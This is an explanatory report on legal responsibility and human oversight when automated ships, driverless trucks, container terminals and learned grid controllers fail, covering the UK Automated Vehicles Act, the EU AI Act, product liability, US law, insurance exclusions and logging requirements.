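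A remote operations centre needs a certificate for each ship it operates, and its operators need qualifications at least equal to those for the same work at sea. A centre with several ships needs a minimum staffing document for each one, plus an overall plan for keeping watch that every flag state involved must approve. Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a review of that approval. There is no maximum number of ships per operator, but a workstation that covers several ships must sort alerts by ship and let the operator pass some to a colleague.

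Only one place may control a ship at a time, and both the ship and the remote control centre must show which place that is. If the connection fails, the ship may have to enter a fallback state its designers chose beforehand. The designers must show that this state does not create an intolerable risk, and a riskier ship may need several fallback states. Anchors must work without a crew, although on most ships someone has to release them by hand.

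The code only partly settles what happens when the centre is abroad, an issue that IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* listed for consideration. The flag state certifies the centre, but its inspectors would presumably need the host country's consent to enter the building. In an emergency, only the host country's police could force the staff to stop.

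### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* moves defined duties from the driver to companies. Every approved vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", with general responsibility for ensuring that it continues to drive itself safely and legally. In its guide to the Act, also titled *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the law firm CMS expects this to be the manufacturer or developer in most cases. The company must have a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to do the job. Its name appears on a public register, so anyone can find out who it is after a crash.

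If nobody in the vehicle is in a position to drive, the journey also needs a licensed operator, who has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on the way. This would apply to a truck carrying only freight. *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the second part of the Act, makes it an offence to use a vehicle that nobody is in a position to control unless an approved system is driving and a licensed operator is overseeing the journey. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone.

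The minister in charge can suspend an approval if they suspect that a vehicle has broken a traffic rule or no longer drives safely enough. The suspension can take effect as soon as the notice goes out. One approval may cover every vehicle of a type, so a single notice could ground a national fleet. But only the companies could physically stop a truck already on the motorway.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* leaves much of the detail to regulations, including any limit on how many vehicles one worker may oversee. An undated official copy of the Act still marks some provisions as not in force. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

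### When the vehicle asks a person to take over

Some vehicles will drive themselves for only part of a journey, with a person on board who can take over. The Act calls this person the "user-in-charge". When the person needs to take over, the vehicle issues a transition demand, a request to take control within a set period. The Act does not fix the length of this period, but it must be long enough for the person to prepare and take over. UN Regulation 157, an international rule on automated lane keeping, generally allows at least ten seconds.

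If a truck travelling at 90 km/h gives its user-in-charge ten seconds to take over, it must drive itself safely and legally for the 250 metres it covers in that time.

| Moment | What the truck must do | Position of the person in the cab |
|---|---|---|
| Before the demand | Drive itself | Not guilty of offences that arise from how the truck drives |
| During the ten seconds | Continue to drive itself | The same |
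| After the person takes over | Nothing | Answers as a driver, but not for the effects of what the truck did earlier if the person then drives carefully |
| After ten seconds without a response | Give a further alert and deal safely with the situation | Loses the immunity, unless the offence results from the truck failing to deal safely with the situation |

The immunity covers only the way the vehicle drives, so the person must be licensed and fit to drive throughout and can still be held liable for unpaid tolls.

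The last row of the table matters most for someone who has fainted. If the truck carries on and hits a car, the person regains immunity because the truck failed to deal safely with the situation. The person must produce enough evidence to raise the point, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. This division of the burden is fair, although most of the evidence will probably be in the company's records.

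None of this protects a remote worker, because a user-in-charge has to be in the vehicle. A truck with an empty cab has nobody on board to receive a transition demand, so it has to reach a safe state by itself if its licensed operator doesn't respond in time.

### Driverless trucks in 2025 and 2026

In spring 2025 the American developer Aurora began regular deliveries between Dallas and Houston in self-driving trucks. Within weeks it put an observer in the driver's seat because PACCAR, which built the trucks, had asked for one, citing prototype parts. Aurora said the observer would not drive and was not needed for safety. By January 2026 it reported about 250,000 driverless miles, a figure that counts miles driven by software even with an observer in the seat. It planned to run another manufacturer's trucks without observers that year.

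Another developer, Kodiak, supplies the driving system for trucks that carry sand to oil wells in west Texas, mostly on private roads. Its customer Atlas Energy Solutions owns the trucks.

Remote staff can advise such trucks or steer them. Aurora's remote staff can answer a truck's query or suggest a path, but they don't steer. Kodiak has also adopted technology that lets a person steer remotely at low speed. Remote steering needs a constant, fast connection, whereas a truck that only receives advice can keep driving itself if the connection drops.

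Since 2017, Texas law has treated the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator for traffic offences. If a fleet buys a truck but licenses its software, the contract may determine who owns the system. Under a law passed in 2025, commercial driverless vehicles also need authorisation from the state, which can suspend it. Companies had to have this authorisation by the end of May 2026.

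Federal rules are still written for trucks with drivers. One rule requires the driver of a truck stopped on the roadside to put out warning triangles within ten minutes. Aurora asked to use flashing lights on the cab instead. The federal truck safety agency refused in December 2024, then granted a temporary waiver in October 2025.

Neither Texas nor the federal government appears to limit how many trucks one person may supervise. Waymo, which carries passengers, told a US senator in early 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants, some of them in the Philippines, on duty at a time for roughly 3,000 cars. That ratio is possible only if the cars seldom need help and can wait safely when they do.

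Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a person to be in charge, as shipping does. This "technical supervisor" can deactivate a vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes.

### One remote worker and ten trucks

Suppose one remote worker supervises ten trucks. Each truck needs help for 3 minutes an hour, at random times independent of the other trucks, so it has a 5% chance of needing help at any moment.

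- No truck needs help: 0.95^10 = 59.9%
- Exactly one does: 10 × 0.05 × 0.95^9 = 31.5%
- Two or more do: 100% − 59.9% − 31.5% = 8.6%

Two or more trucks therefore need help at the same time for about five minutes in every hour, although the worker has only 30 minutes of work an hour. When a truck requests help, the chance that at least one of the other nine already needs it is 1 − 0.95^9, or 37%.

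The 8.6% is also too low for a single worker, because it was calculated as if every truck got help immediately. A second truck actually has to wait, and a third may join it. In a standard queueing model where the length of help varies around an average of 3 minutes, two or more trucks need help about 21% of the time. The average wait is about two minutes, during which a truck at 90 km/h travels three kilometres.

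A second worker would make a large difference because, by the simple estimate, three or more trucks need help at the same time only about 1.2% of the time, or 41 seconds an hour. But bad weather, like the ice storm in the control-room example, could leave all ten trucks needing help at once, and a single worker would then take 27 minutes to reach the last one.

The trucks therefore need rules for waiting, and these rules have to work without a connection.

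| Situation | What the truck does while it waits |
|---|---|
| The problem is far ahead, such as a closed exit | Drives on and takes another approved route |
| It can still drive, but with a fault | Slows down and leaves at the next exit or rest area |
| It cannot safely go further | Stops on the shoulder with its warning lights on |
| It is in a tunnel or on a railway crossing | Gets clear before stopping, if it can |
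| It is already stuck in a traffic lane | Stays there with its lights on, goes to the front of the queue and triggers a call to the police |

The worker should take requests in order of danger, not arrival. If trucks need a person's answer within seconds to avoid a collision, one worker can't safely supervise even two of them.

### Who can halt a container terminal

The problem also arises in more controlled places, such as APM Terminals' Maasvlakte II site in Rotterdam. Driverless battery-powered vehicles carry containers between the quay and the storage area, automatic cranes stack them, and people operate the quay cranes from a control room. The port authority owns the land, and APM Terminals, part of the shipping group Maersk, runs the site.

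Several people can halt different parts of an automated terminal. These terminals keep people out of the area where the vehicles run, and a worker who needs to enter can usually have that zone shut down. The control room can stop a crane or all the vehicles. The harbour master can stop ships from arriving, but doesn't run the cranes.

In June 2017 the terminal stopped for days, though none of them had chosen to stop it. The NotPetya malware had spread through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program and disabled Maersk's computers around the world. The terminal couldn't work without the systems that tracked its containers, even though the cranes were not the target.

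Stopping the machines at a terminal is fairly safe because the vehicles are slow and most containers can wait. But trucks soon fill the roads outside, refrigerated cargo needs power, and ships have to go elsewhere. A terminal operator can halt its own machines in a minute, but it needs the port authority, the road authority and the shipping companies to deal with the consequences.

### Naming a person or naming a company

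If a driverless truck stops on a railway crossing four minutes before a train is due, the railway's signaller has to find someone who can move the truck, or learn quickly that nobody can.

A rule that names a person works well here, provided that the signaller has that person's number. The named person knows that they are responsible for the truck and can act without asking a manager. Shipping has long protected this power, and the new code preserves the master's "overriding authority".

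That person may have very little control. If the connection is down, or nine other trucks need help, they can't move the truck, even if they are clearly responsible for it. They probably can't change the software that stopped it either. A ship's master ashore is in the same position if a supplier's update changes how the ship avoids collisions. The code requires companies that develop or operate the software to set up ways to account for it, but the master is still responsible for the ship's safe operation.

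Naming a company gives the duty to the party that can fix the problem permanently. The developer can correct a fault in every truck and pay for enough staff, and it can lose its approval if it does neither. Naming the company also makes it harder to blame one tired worker for failures in a fleet that the company understaffed.

But a company can respond only if somebody with authority to act is on duty. Britain's Act also names two companies for a truck with nobody aboard. The licensed operator has to respond when the truck stops but may be unable to change its software. The developer can change the software but may not know that the operator has one worker for ten trucks. If a software fault stopped the truck and it stayed there because nobody responded, both companies contributed.

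For freight, it would probably be better to name both the developer and the operator, with each answering for the part it controls. A named person on duty would have authority to stop or move each vehicle. The regulator should approve how many vehicles each person oversees, based on the worst hour the company can reasonably expect rather than the average one. IMO's code comes close to this for ships, because each flag state approves the staffing of a centre. British ministers could do the same for trucks through the operator licence.

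## Assigning legal duties and liability

If a developer and an operator are named in advance, a signaller knows whom to call, but that doesn't settle who should pay for damage when both did their jobs properly, which can easily happen on a power grid.

Suppose a grid company supplies a city and uses a vendor's learned controller to run its batteries. Lightning strikes a line, and protection clears the fault as it should. The dip in voltage makes thousands of household inverters disconnect, as their connection rule requires. The controller raises the batteries' output to make up the loss, staying within the limits the grid company set. The extra power overloads a transformer, protection disconnects it, and the city loses power for five hours. The outage causes €40 million in losses, even though every device met its specification.

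### Who should answer for it

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that people are normally responsible for a machine only if they know how it will behave and can control it. A machine that keeps learning while in use weakens both conditions, because its maker no longer knows the rules it follows, which its owner never knew. Blaming either of them would then be unjust.

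In this outage, his argument applies only to the controller. The inverters and the transformer's protection followed fixed rules that anyone could read. An engineer could probably have predicted the failure by modelling those rules together with the battery limits and the transformer's rating, but no one had the job of doing so. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) lists four forms of the gap from earlier research: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. The outage best fits a gap in active responsibility, where nobody takes up the duty to prevent a harm. Lawmakers can close that gap by assigning the duty to someone.

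The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was more worried about the wrong person being blamed. In what she calls a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the companies behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin's commentary for the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's JOLT Digest, applies the idea to the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The driver pleaded guilty to a lesser charge in 2023 and received probation.

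The driver had been streaming a television show, so she may have deserved some blame. Htin attributes her lapse to the limits on attention that Bainbridge described. She could have been subject to those limits and still partly at fault, but Uber had chosen to rely on one person's attention.

In the invented outage, the nearest human is the control-room operator. Suppose her screen showed the transformer's load rising for 40 seconds and she did nothing. An inquiry could easily report that she failed to intervene, even though she could not see how many inverters had disconnected and no available action would have worked in 40 seconds. Elish's idea is a good reason not to blame her, but it doesn't settle who should pay.

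Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control in 2018. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its environment. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Neither condition requires a person at the controls, so even protection equipment could satisfy both.

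Each device in the outage roughly passes the tracking test on its own. The controller served the grid company's aim of replacing lost power, and the inverter rule served an old aim of getting small generators off the grid during a disturbance. But together they defeated the aim of keeping the city supplied. The tracing test also fails, because the engineer who set the battery limits understood the batteries and knew she would answer for them, but nobody had told her how many inverters shared a setting. Before an outage, a company can use tracking and tracing to find that nobody is in a position to answer for how the devices behave together. Afterwards, the two conditions help explain what was missing, but they don't determine how to divide liability.

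Another reply is that someone can accept responsibility beforehand. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested this for military robots in 2015: a person of high enough standing would agree to answer for whatever the machine did. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act has a similar effect for companies. Such a promise can settle who pays, but it's less clear that it can settle who deserves blame, since agreeing to take the blame for something doesn't make it one's fault. Households with solar panels also couldn't make such a promise, because they couldn't afford to keep it.

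DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that the risk of losing their job over a reckless decision restrains human operators before they act. An AI system has no job to lose, so the consequences fall only on the organisation around it. Unless the organisation puts controls in place beforehand, liability arrives "mainly as a postmortem fact". He recommends that the process proposing an action should not be the only one that approves and audits it. DeBardeleben writes about scientific computing and does not test his argument, but it also applies to a grid company that accepts liability and changes nothing else.

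For compensation, the most workable of these ideas seems to be having a party accept responsibility in advance, as long as that party can also change the equipment. The grid company could reasonably accept responsibility for its batteries, but it has much less reason to do so for an inverter rule that somebody else wrote.

### The EU AI Act's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties fall mainly on the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

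| | Provider (here, the vendor) | Deployer (here, the grid company) |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it safely | Assign people who have the competence, training and authority to do this |
| Instructions | Explain how to use and oversee the system | Follow the instructions |
| Operation | Manage risks and test accuracy and robustness | Monitor the system and suspend its use if it presents a risk |
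| Records | Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

These duties cover most of what a supervisor needs, but the Act sets no minimum time for a person to respond. It requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and its context. For a controller that acts within a second, oversight would have to consist of limits set in advance and a way to switch the controller off.

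A deployer such as the grid company becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, if it substantially modifies a high-risk controller. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the original provider must then give the company certain information, technical access and assistance. Suppliers of models and components also need written agreements. Breaching these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

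The Act regulates infrastructure more lightly in two respects. Deployers don't have to assess effects on fundamental rights, and the people affected have no right under the Act to an explanation of an individual decision. A household therefore cannot use the Act to find out why a controller cut power to its street and not the next one.

The AI Act's high-risk duties for infrastructure will apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Companies that follow the official standards are presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April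 and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management. The new date won't move automatically if the other standards are late.

The delay matters more for systems that companies install before the deadline. Legal 500 notes that a high-risk system already on the market or in service by then comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private grid company could install the controller in November 2027 and run it for years without these duties. Frequent retraining might count as a significant design change, but companies and regulators could easily disagree.

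### What counts as a safety component

All these duties depend on whether the controller is a safety component, which isn't obvious. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) offer a non-binding interpretation, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission had not adopted a final version of the guidelines by 20 November 2026.

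McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, lists three conditions, all of which a system must meet to count as high-risk. Its provider must intend it as a safety component, its use must relate to one of the listed services, and a government must have designated the organisation using it as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk at a national grid company and unregulated at a small aggregator. The warehouse battery described earlier would probably not count as high-risk, even though its vendor can reach 2,000 megawatts of similar equipment.

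The draft limits safety components to systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. It excludes software that only advises, informs or improves efficiency.

| High-risk in the draft | Not high-risk in the draft |
|---|---|
| Monitoring traffic and adjusting traffic lights | Analysing traffic flow without directly changing anything |
| Sensing pressure in a drinking-water network | Predicting maintenance for a gas pipeline that has independent safety systems |
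| Guarding the perimeter of electricity sites | Monitoring a grid's computer networks for cyberattacks |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Warning a control room about a likely outage |

The two examples in the last row are hard to tell apart because both systems look for anomalies and leave the decision to a person. The European Commission's examples also exclude a tool that forecasts grid imbalances. The Commission accepts that the tool's errors could affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but says the link between the tool and the harm is indirect. However, the harm in the August 2003 outage began with a frozen alarm program, which was also a very indirect cause.

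The role of the human supervisor is another difficulty. According to Legal 500, the draft says that involving a person in the decision doesn't by itself keep a system out of the high-risk category. Yet the explanation for excluding the outage warning relies partly on the control room deciding what to do.

The Act's preamble describes infrastructure safety components as systems that are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. The Commission accordingly compares a tool that detects heavy objects on weak bridges to an emergency button. Read literally, the preamble could make software that monitors the grid high-risk but not software that runs it. The traffic-light example conflicts with that reading, because adjusting the lights is part of running the traffic. A court would probably avoid the literal reading, but a vendor could argue for it.

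The draft, which appeared in May 2026, also interprets a definition that the Omnibus changed in July. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, whether a system has a safety function depends on the purpose the provider chose, and optimising performance or automating a task is not enough. A vendor that sells its battery controller as a way to earn more from trading might therefore avoid the category, although Legal 500 warns that small print won't help if the marketing promotes a high-risk use.

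However, the amended wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* also includes a component whose failure or malfunctioning "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". A battery controller that can black out a city seems to qualify. The final guidelines should clarify how this wording fits with the requirement of direct protection. Until then, a grid company would be sensible to treat such a controller as high-risk and write the oversight duties into its purchase contract.

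None of this would apply to the inverters in the hypothetical outage. They follow a fixed rule that people wrote, so they contain no AI as the Act defines it, and the Act regulates each system separately.

### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

The AI Act lets authorities fine companies but gives victims no right to compensation. The Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Compensation therefore depends on national law and on the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

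The directive makes a manufacturer pay for damage from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. Software now counts as a product, whether it is built into a device or runs in the cloud, but free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. A manufacturer also remains liable for updates it controls and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. These rules suit cloud-connected equipment such as the household inverter.

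A product can be defective even if it met its specification. The court asks whether it was as safe as people are entitled to expect, considering its ability to learn and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. A controller whose design did not account for the risk of many inverters disconnecting might fail this test. An inverter manufacturer has a better defence, because it is not liable for a defect that results from complying with legal requirements. If a rule like Germany's 50.2 Hz setting was mandatory, that defence could protect every manufacturer that followed it.

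A household would find it difficult to prove a defect in a learned controller. According to Htin, if technical complexity makes the causal link excessively hard to prove, the court must presume it, and the developer must then rebut it. The claimant must still show that the defect or the causal link is likely, a condition Htin omits. The court can also order the company to disclose relevant evidence.

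Only individuals, and insurers or others who take over an individual's claim, can seek compensation under the directive. They can recover for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. The directive does not cover purely financial losses or damage to property used only for work. These limits would exclude much of the loss in the invented outage.

| Loss | Amount | Could the directive cover it? |
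|---|---|---|
| Lost production and sales, with no physical damage | €27 million | No |
| Ruined stock and machinery at businesses | €6 million | No |
| Spoiled food and broken appliances in homes | €3 million | Yes |
| Injuries | €1 million | Yes |
| The grid company's own repairs and emergency work | €3 million | No |

At most €4 million, or 10% of the total, falls under the directive. The amount recovered may be lower, because few households will sue over a freezer of spoiled food. In some countries, consumer groups could bring the claims jointly.

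Electricity is also a product under the directive. In 2022 the Court of Justice held, under the old version, that a French distribution company counted as a producer because it changed the voltage before delivering the power. A customer whose television burned out in a surge could therefore claim against the distribution company. An outage is harder to fit into this reasoning because the company has delivered no electricity that could be defective, though the surge when power returns might qualify.

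### Penalties and lawsuits in the United States

American grid companies face regulatory penalties and private lawsuits separately. Mondaq asks whether a company is as exposed when an AI system's decision breaches a mandatory reliability standard as it would be for a human decision. It probably is, because the standard binds the registered company however it made the decision. Even unintentional violations can bring penalties. Under NERC's sanction guidelines, the penalty depends partly on the company's record, whether it reported itself and cooperated, and whether management was involved in an intentional violation. A generator that fails to deliver promised power during a shortage may also owe a penalty under its market contract, but none of these penalties compensates the people who lost power.

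Customers would have to sue, mainly under state law, and Mondaq lists three legal theories they could use. For negligence, they would argue that the generator tested or supervised its AI inadequately. For product liability, they would argue that the vendor's algorithm was defective. Strict liability could apply without any fault if using the AI counted as an abnormally dangerous activity.

All three are hard to apply to an outage. Many utilities have state-approved tariffs that make them liable to customers only for gross negligence or worse. Courts may also limit who can sue. After New York City's 1977 blackout, the state's highest court held that Con Edison owed no duty to a 77-year-old tenant who had fallen on his building's dark stairs. The landlord, not the tenant, was the customer for the electricity in the common areas, and the judges worried about unlimited liability to millions of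 people.

Product liability usually doesn't cover purely financial losses, and American courts disagree about when software is a product. Strict liability looks weakest, because courts generally reserve it for uncommon activities that stay highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Supplying electricity is very common, though a claimant might argue that giving a learned model control of a city's supply is still unusual. That argument will get weaker as more utilities do it.

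State regulators could set clearer duties, but few have begun to. As of August 2026, no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, and only Arizona's had opened a formal inquiry. The Arizona commission asked electricity, gas and water utilities how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning, and expected to hold a workshop in October. Those subjects are a sensible start, but they leave out live control, where a wrong decision would do the most immediate harm.

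### Montana's Right to Compute Act

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires very little of organisations that use AI to control critical infrastructure. When a "critical artificial intelligence system" controls a critical infrastructure facility in whole or in part, the organisation using it must develop a reasonable risk management policy. In writing the policy, it must consider guidance such as the AI risk framework from NIST, the American standards institute. A plan that the organisation prepared under federal requirements also counts.

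The bill originally also required the ability to disable the AI's control "and revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time", according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. Legislators removed that duty but kept the policy. California's failed SB 833 would have required much more human involvement, but only from state agencies.

The remaining wording has several gaps. The Act requires the policy "after deploying the system" but sets no deadline, so a company may start without one. It doesn't name a regulator to check the policy or set a penalty for not having one. It defines critical AI by its role in a "consequential decision" but never defines that phrase. It also cites an international standard as "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently meaning ISO/IEC 42001, and the error is still in the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by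 critical artificial intelligence system* (2025).

The duty could still matter in a lawsuit. If the grid company in the example were in Montana and had no policy, a customer could cite the missing policy as evidence of carelessness. If the company did have a policy, it could use it to show that it had taken care, even if the policy didn't mention inverters.

Most of the Act protects the use of computers from government restrictions. A restriction that infringes on property rights or free expression must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The Act's non-exhaustive list of such interests includes requiring a risk management policy but doesn't mention a shutdown requirement. A Montana agency that later wanted to restore the shutdown duty might therefore have to defend it in court.

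### What reasonable oversight means in negligence

A negligence claim turns on what a reasonable company would have done. Htin approaches this through a formula from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in an American case about a runaway barge. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution when:

B < P × L

B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P is the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. If a precaution only reduces the risk, P is best read as the reduction in probability. Suppose studying the batteries and inverters together costs €100,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of the outage from 2% to 1%. The expected saving is 1% of the €40 million loss, or €400,000 a year, which is more than the study costs, so omitting it would be negligent.

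Suppose instead that the company could put a second person on every shift for €500,000 a year. With 40 seconds to act, this person might reduce the chance only from 2% to 1.9%, which is worth €40,000. By the same formula, leaving out the second person is not negligent. A law that required more people in the room would make the company buy the worse precaution.

Htin argues that the formula doesn't work for human oversight of opaque AI. If a company uses AI because it finds patterns that people can't see, checking its output may be impossible, and B is effectively infinite. Failing to check would then never be negligent. Courts may instead reason backwards from the accident and assume somebody was careless. Htin expects this to turn the person on duty into a "liability sponge".

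He proposes replacing the vague duty to watch with duties a court can verify. The organisation using the AI would have to design the work around human abilities and train people for the system's failures. The developer would have to show that its system is robust and that people can oversee it. If AI caused harm that nobody could explain, the court would presume the developer was negligent unless the developer had followed a recognised risk management standard. Both would have to keep monitoring the system after release.

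The duty to train for failure is the strongest part because it is based on evidence about how people supervise automation. In a 2016 experiment that Htin cites, every participant in a simulated fire followed a robot towards a blocked exit, even though the robot had malfunctioned before and a marked exit was available. A company that knows this can't reasonably claim that an untrained person was an adequate safeguard.

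The protection for following a standard is more doubtful. Htin would treat compliance as initial evidence of reasonable care, and he notes that a Texas law already offers a similar defence. But a vendor could complete every document in NIST's framework and still train its controller on data that includes no mass disconnection of inverters. His presumption also wouldn't apply to the hypothetical outage, because engineers could explain it within days.

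Htin prefers negligence to strict liability, which he thinks would burden innovation and discourage open-source development. Negligence also lets the standard of care change as a system changes. But it leaves victims without compensation when everyone took reasonable care. That may be acceptable for a rare outage that hurts many people a little, but it's harder to accept for someone whose medical equipment stopped.

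The formula works poorly when applied to one household at a time, since changing a single inverter hardly affects the risk. Htin holds developers responsible for opaque models, using the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. For the inverters, that is probably the party that can change the shared setting, meaning the manufacturer or whoever wrote the rule.

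### A €40 million outage and a €2 million cap

The grid company's contract limits the vendor's liability to €2 million. Such limits are common, because a vendor that earns €500,000 a year from a product is reluctant to risk €40 million on it. The grid company would have to bear the other €38 million only if the law made it compensate everybody in full.

Suppose the law of an invented country works as follows:

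- A company at fault must compensate customers for injuries and damaged property, but not for lost business without physical damage.
- Customers may claim from the vendor directly. They never signed its contract, so the cap doesn't bind them.
- The cap covers everything that the vendor owes the grid company, unless the vendor concealed a fault it knew about.

Customers' injuries and damaged property come to €10 million, and the grid company has its own loss of €3 million.

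| Finding | Vendor bears | Grid company bears | Customers bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody at fault and no defective product | €0 | €3 million | €37 million |
| Grid company alone at fault | €0 | €13 million | €27 million |
| Vendor alone at fault | €12 million | €1 million | €27 million |
| Both equally at fault, and customers claim from the grid company | €2 million | €11 million | €27 million |
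| Vendor alone at fault and concealed the fault | €13 million | €0 | €27 million |
| Vendor at fault, but a different law makes the grid company compensate everyone | €2 million | €38 million | €0 |

When the vendor alone is at fault, it pays customers €10 million directly and the grid company €2 million. The cap saves it only €1 million. The cap matters more when both companies are at fault and customers claim against the grid company, which they know and can easily find. Without the cap, each company would bear half of the €13 million total, or €6.5 million. The cap moves €4.5 million of the vendor's share to the grid company.

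Even if every specification was met, a court could still decide that the grid company was careless because it never studied the batteries and inverters together, or that the vendor should have warned it to do so. The regulators who wrote the inverter rule may have had the cheapest way to prevent the outage, but the table leaves them out because claims against regulators are hard to win in most countries.

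Actual liability rules are more complicated. Germany, for example, limits what a grid company owes a low-voltage customer for property damage to €5,000 unless the company was more than ordinarily negligent. Such a limit would shift some of the €10 million back to customers, especially businesses with expensive stock.

The division of losses also affects who will pay for precautions. The joint study costs €100,000 a year and saves society €400,000. A vendor that can never lose more than €2 million saves at most €20,000 by commissioning it, so it has no financial reason to. A grid company that expects to bear €13 million saves €130,000 and should pay for the study. If it expects courts to find nobody at fault, it saves only €30,000 and may leave the study undone. In that case a regulator has to require the study, because neither company is liable for enough to make it worthwhile.

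The grid company could negotiate a higher cap, or an exception for settings that the vendor changes without notice. But a higher cap helps only up to the amount the vendor can pay. If the vendor has €5 million in assets and no insurance, the grid company is unlikely to recover much more than €5 million, even with a cap of €40 million.

### What insurance may exclude

Insurance may cover less of these losses than the companies expect. Mondaq warns that standard liability and property policies may exclude losses from AI, or contain cyber exclusions that leave gaps. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, an insurance data company, to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. That wording might not apply to the battery controller, which generates no text or images, but a broader exclusion for any "artificial intelligence" would.

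An older exclusion may matter more for a utility. One standard American clause excludes injury or damage caused by a failure to supply electricity, unless sudden and accidental damage to the utility's own equipment caused the failure. In the hypothetical outage, the transformer's protection worked correctly when it disconnected the transformer, and no equipment was damaged. The insurer could refuse to cover the customers' €10 million for that reason alone.

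The businesses would have a similar problem with their €27 million. Ordinary business interruption insurance pays when physical damage stops the policyholder's own work. Extensions for utility failures often require damage to the utility's equipment. They may also begin only after a waiting period, so an extension with a 12-hour waiting period would pay nothing for a five-hour outage.

Courts don't always accept a narrow reading of "damage". After the blackout of August 2003, a group of supermarkets claimed for spoiled food, and their insurer argued that protective equipment had shut the grid down without damaging it. In 2009 a New Jersey appeals court found the term ambiguous and decided for the supermarkets, holding that a grid that couldn't deliver power was physically damaged. Another court could disagree, and an insurer can rewrite the clause at the next renewal. Before installing the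 controller, the grid company should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy would cover an outage in which every device worked.

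## Watching the system, reporting failures and finding who answers

A grid company that tells its insurer that every device worked has to prove it with records. So does a vendor that denies fault or a control-room operator who says she had only 40 seconds to act.

### What to record

To reconstruct an automatic action, an investigator needs six kinds of record. For the 20 MW battery and limiter described earlier, they would look like this:

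| Record | For the battery | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Frequency, voltage and output readings, with any sensor warnings | Nobody can tell a bad decision from a bad reading |
| Command | Output requested, permitted and delivered | The limiter hides the controller's errors |
| Software version | The exact program and trained model in use | Engineers test a version that wasn't running |
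| Settings | The limits in force, and who last changed them | The utility relies on settings from the day of connection |
| Approvals | Who approved what, when, and what their screen showed | Someone takes the blame for information they never had |
| Synchronised time | A clock that agrees with everyone else's | Nobody can tell which event came first |

The log should also cover periods when the controller did nothing, because failing to respond can be the fault. For an AI agent, the log should include its instructions, the documents it read and every tool it used. If a supplier hosts the model, the version that made the decision may no longer exist when someone investigates.

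Storage limits are a poor reason not to keep a log. Ten 200-byte records a second come to about 173 megabytes a day, or 32 gigabytes over the six months that the EU's AI Act requires deployers to keep logs. A household inverter could store only its setting changes and the few seconds around each disconnection. The controller should not be able to alter its own log, and someone other than the vendor should hold a copy.

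If one plant's disconnection causes another plant to disconnect a second later, and the second plant's clock is two seconds slow, the records will put the effect before the cause. NERC's standard for disturbance recorders requires their clocks to be within two milliseconds of universal time.

The investigators of the April 2025 Iberian blackout lacked some of these records. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes their admission that poorly synchronised data made the exact sequence of events hard to determine. They also could not find out why some plants disconnected before the collapse, because the owners of those plants had no fault recordings. The article's author, Paul McArdle, reasonably asks how complete the official account of the causes can be.

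### Detecting drift and returning to the fallback

A learned model drifts, or loses accuracy, when conditions move away from those in its training data. The loss is often too small to notice in any single result.

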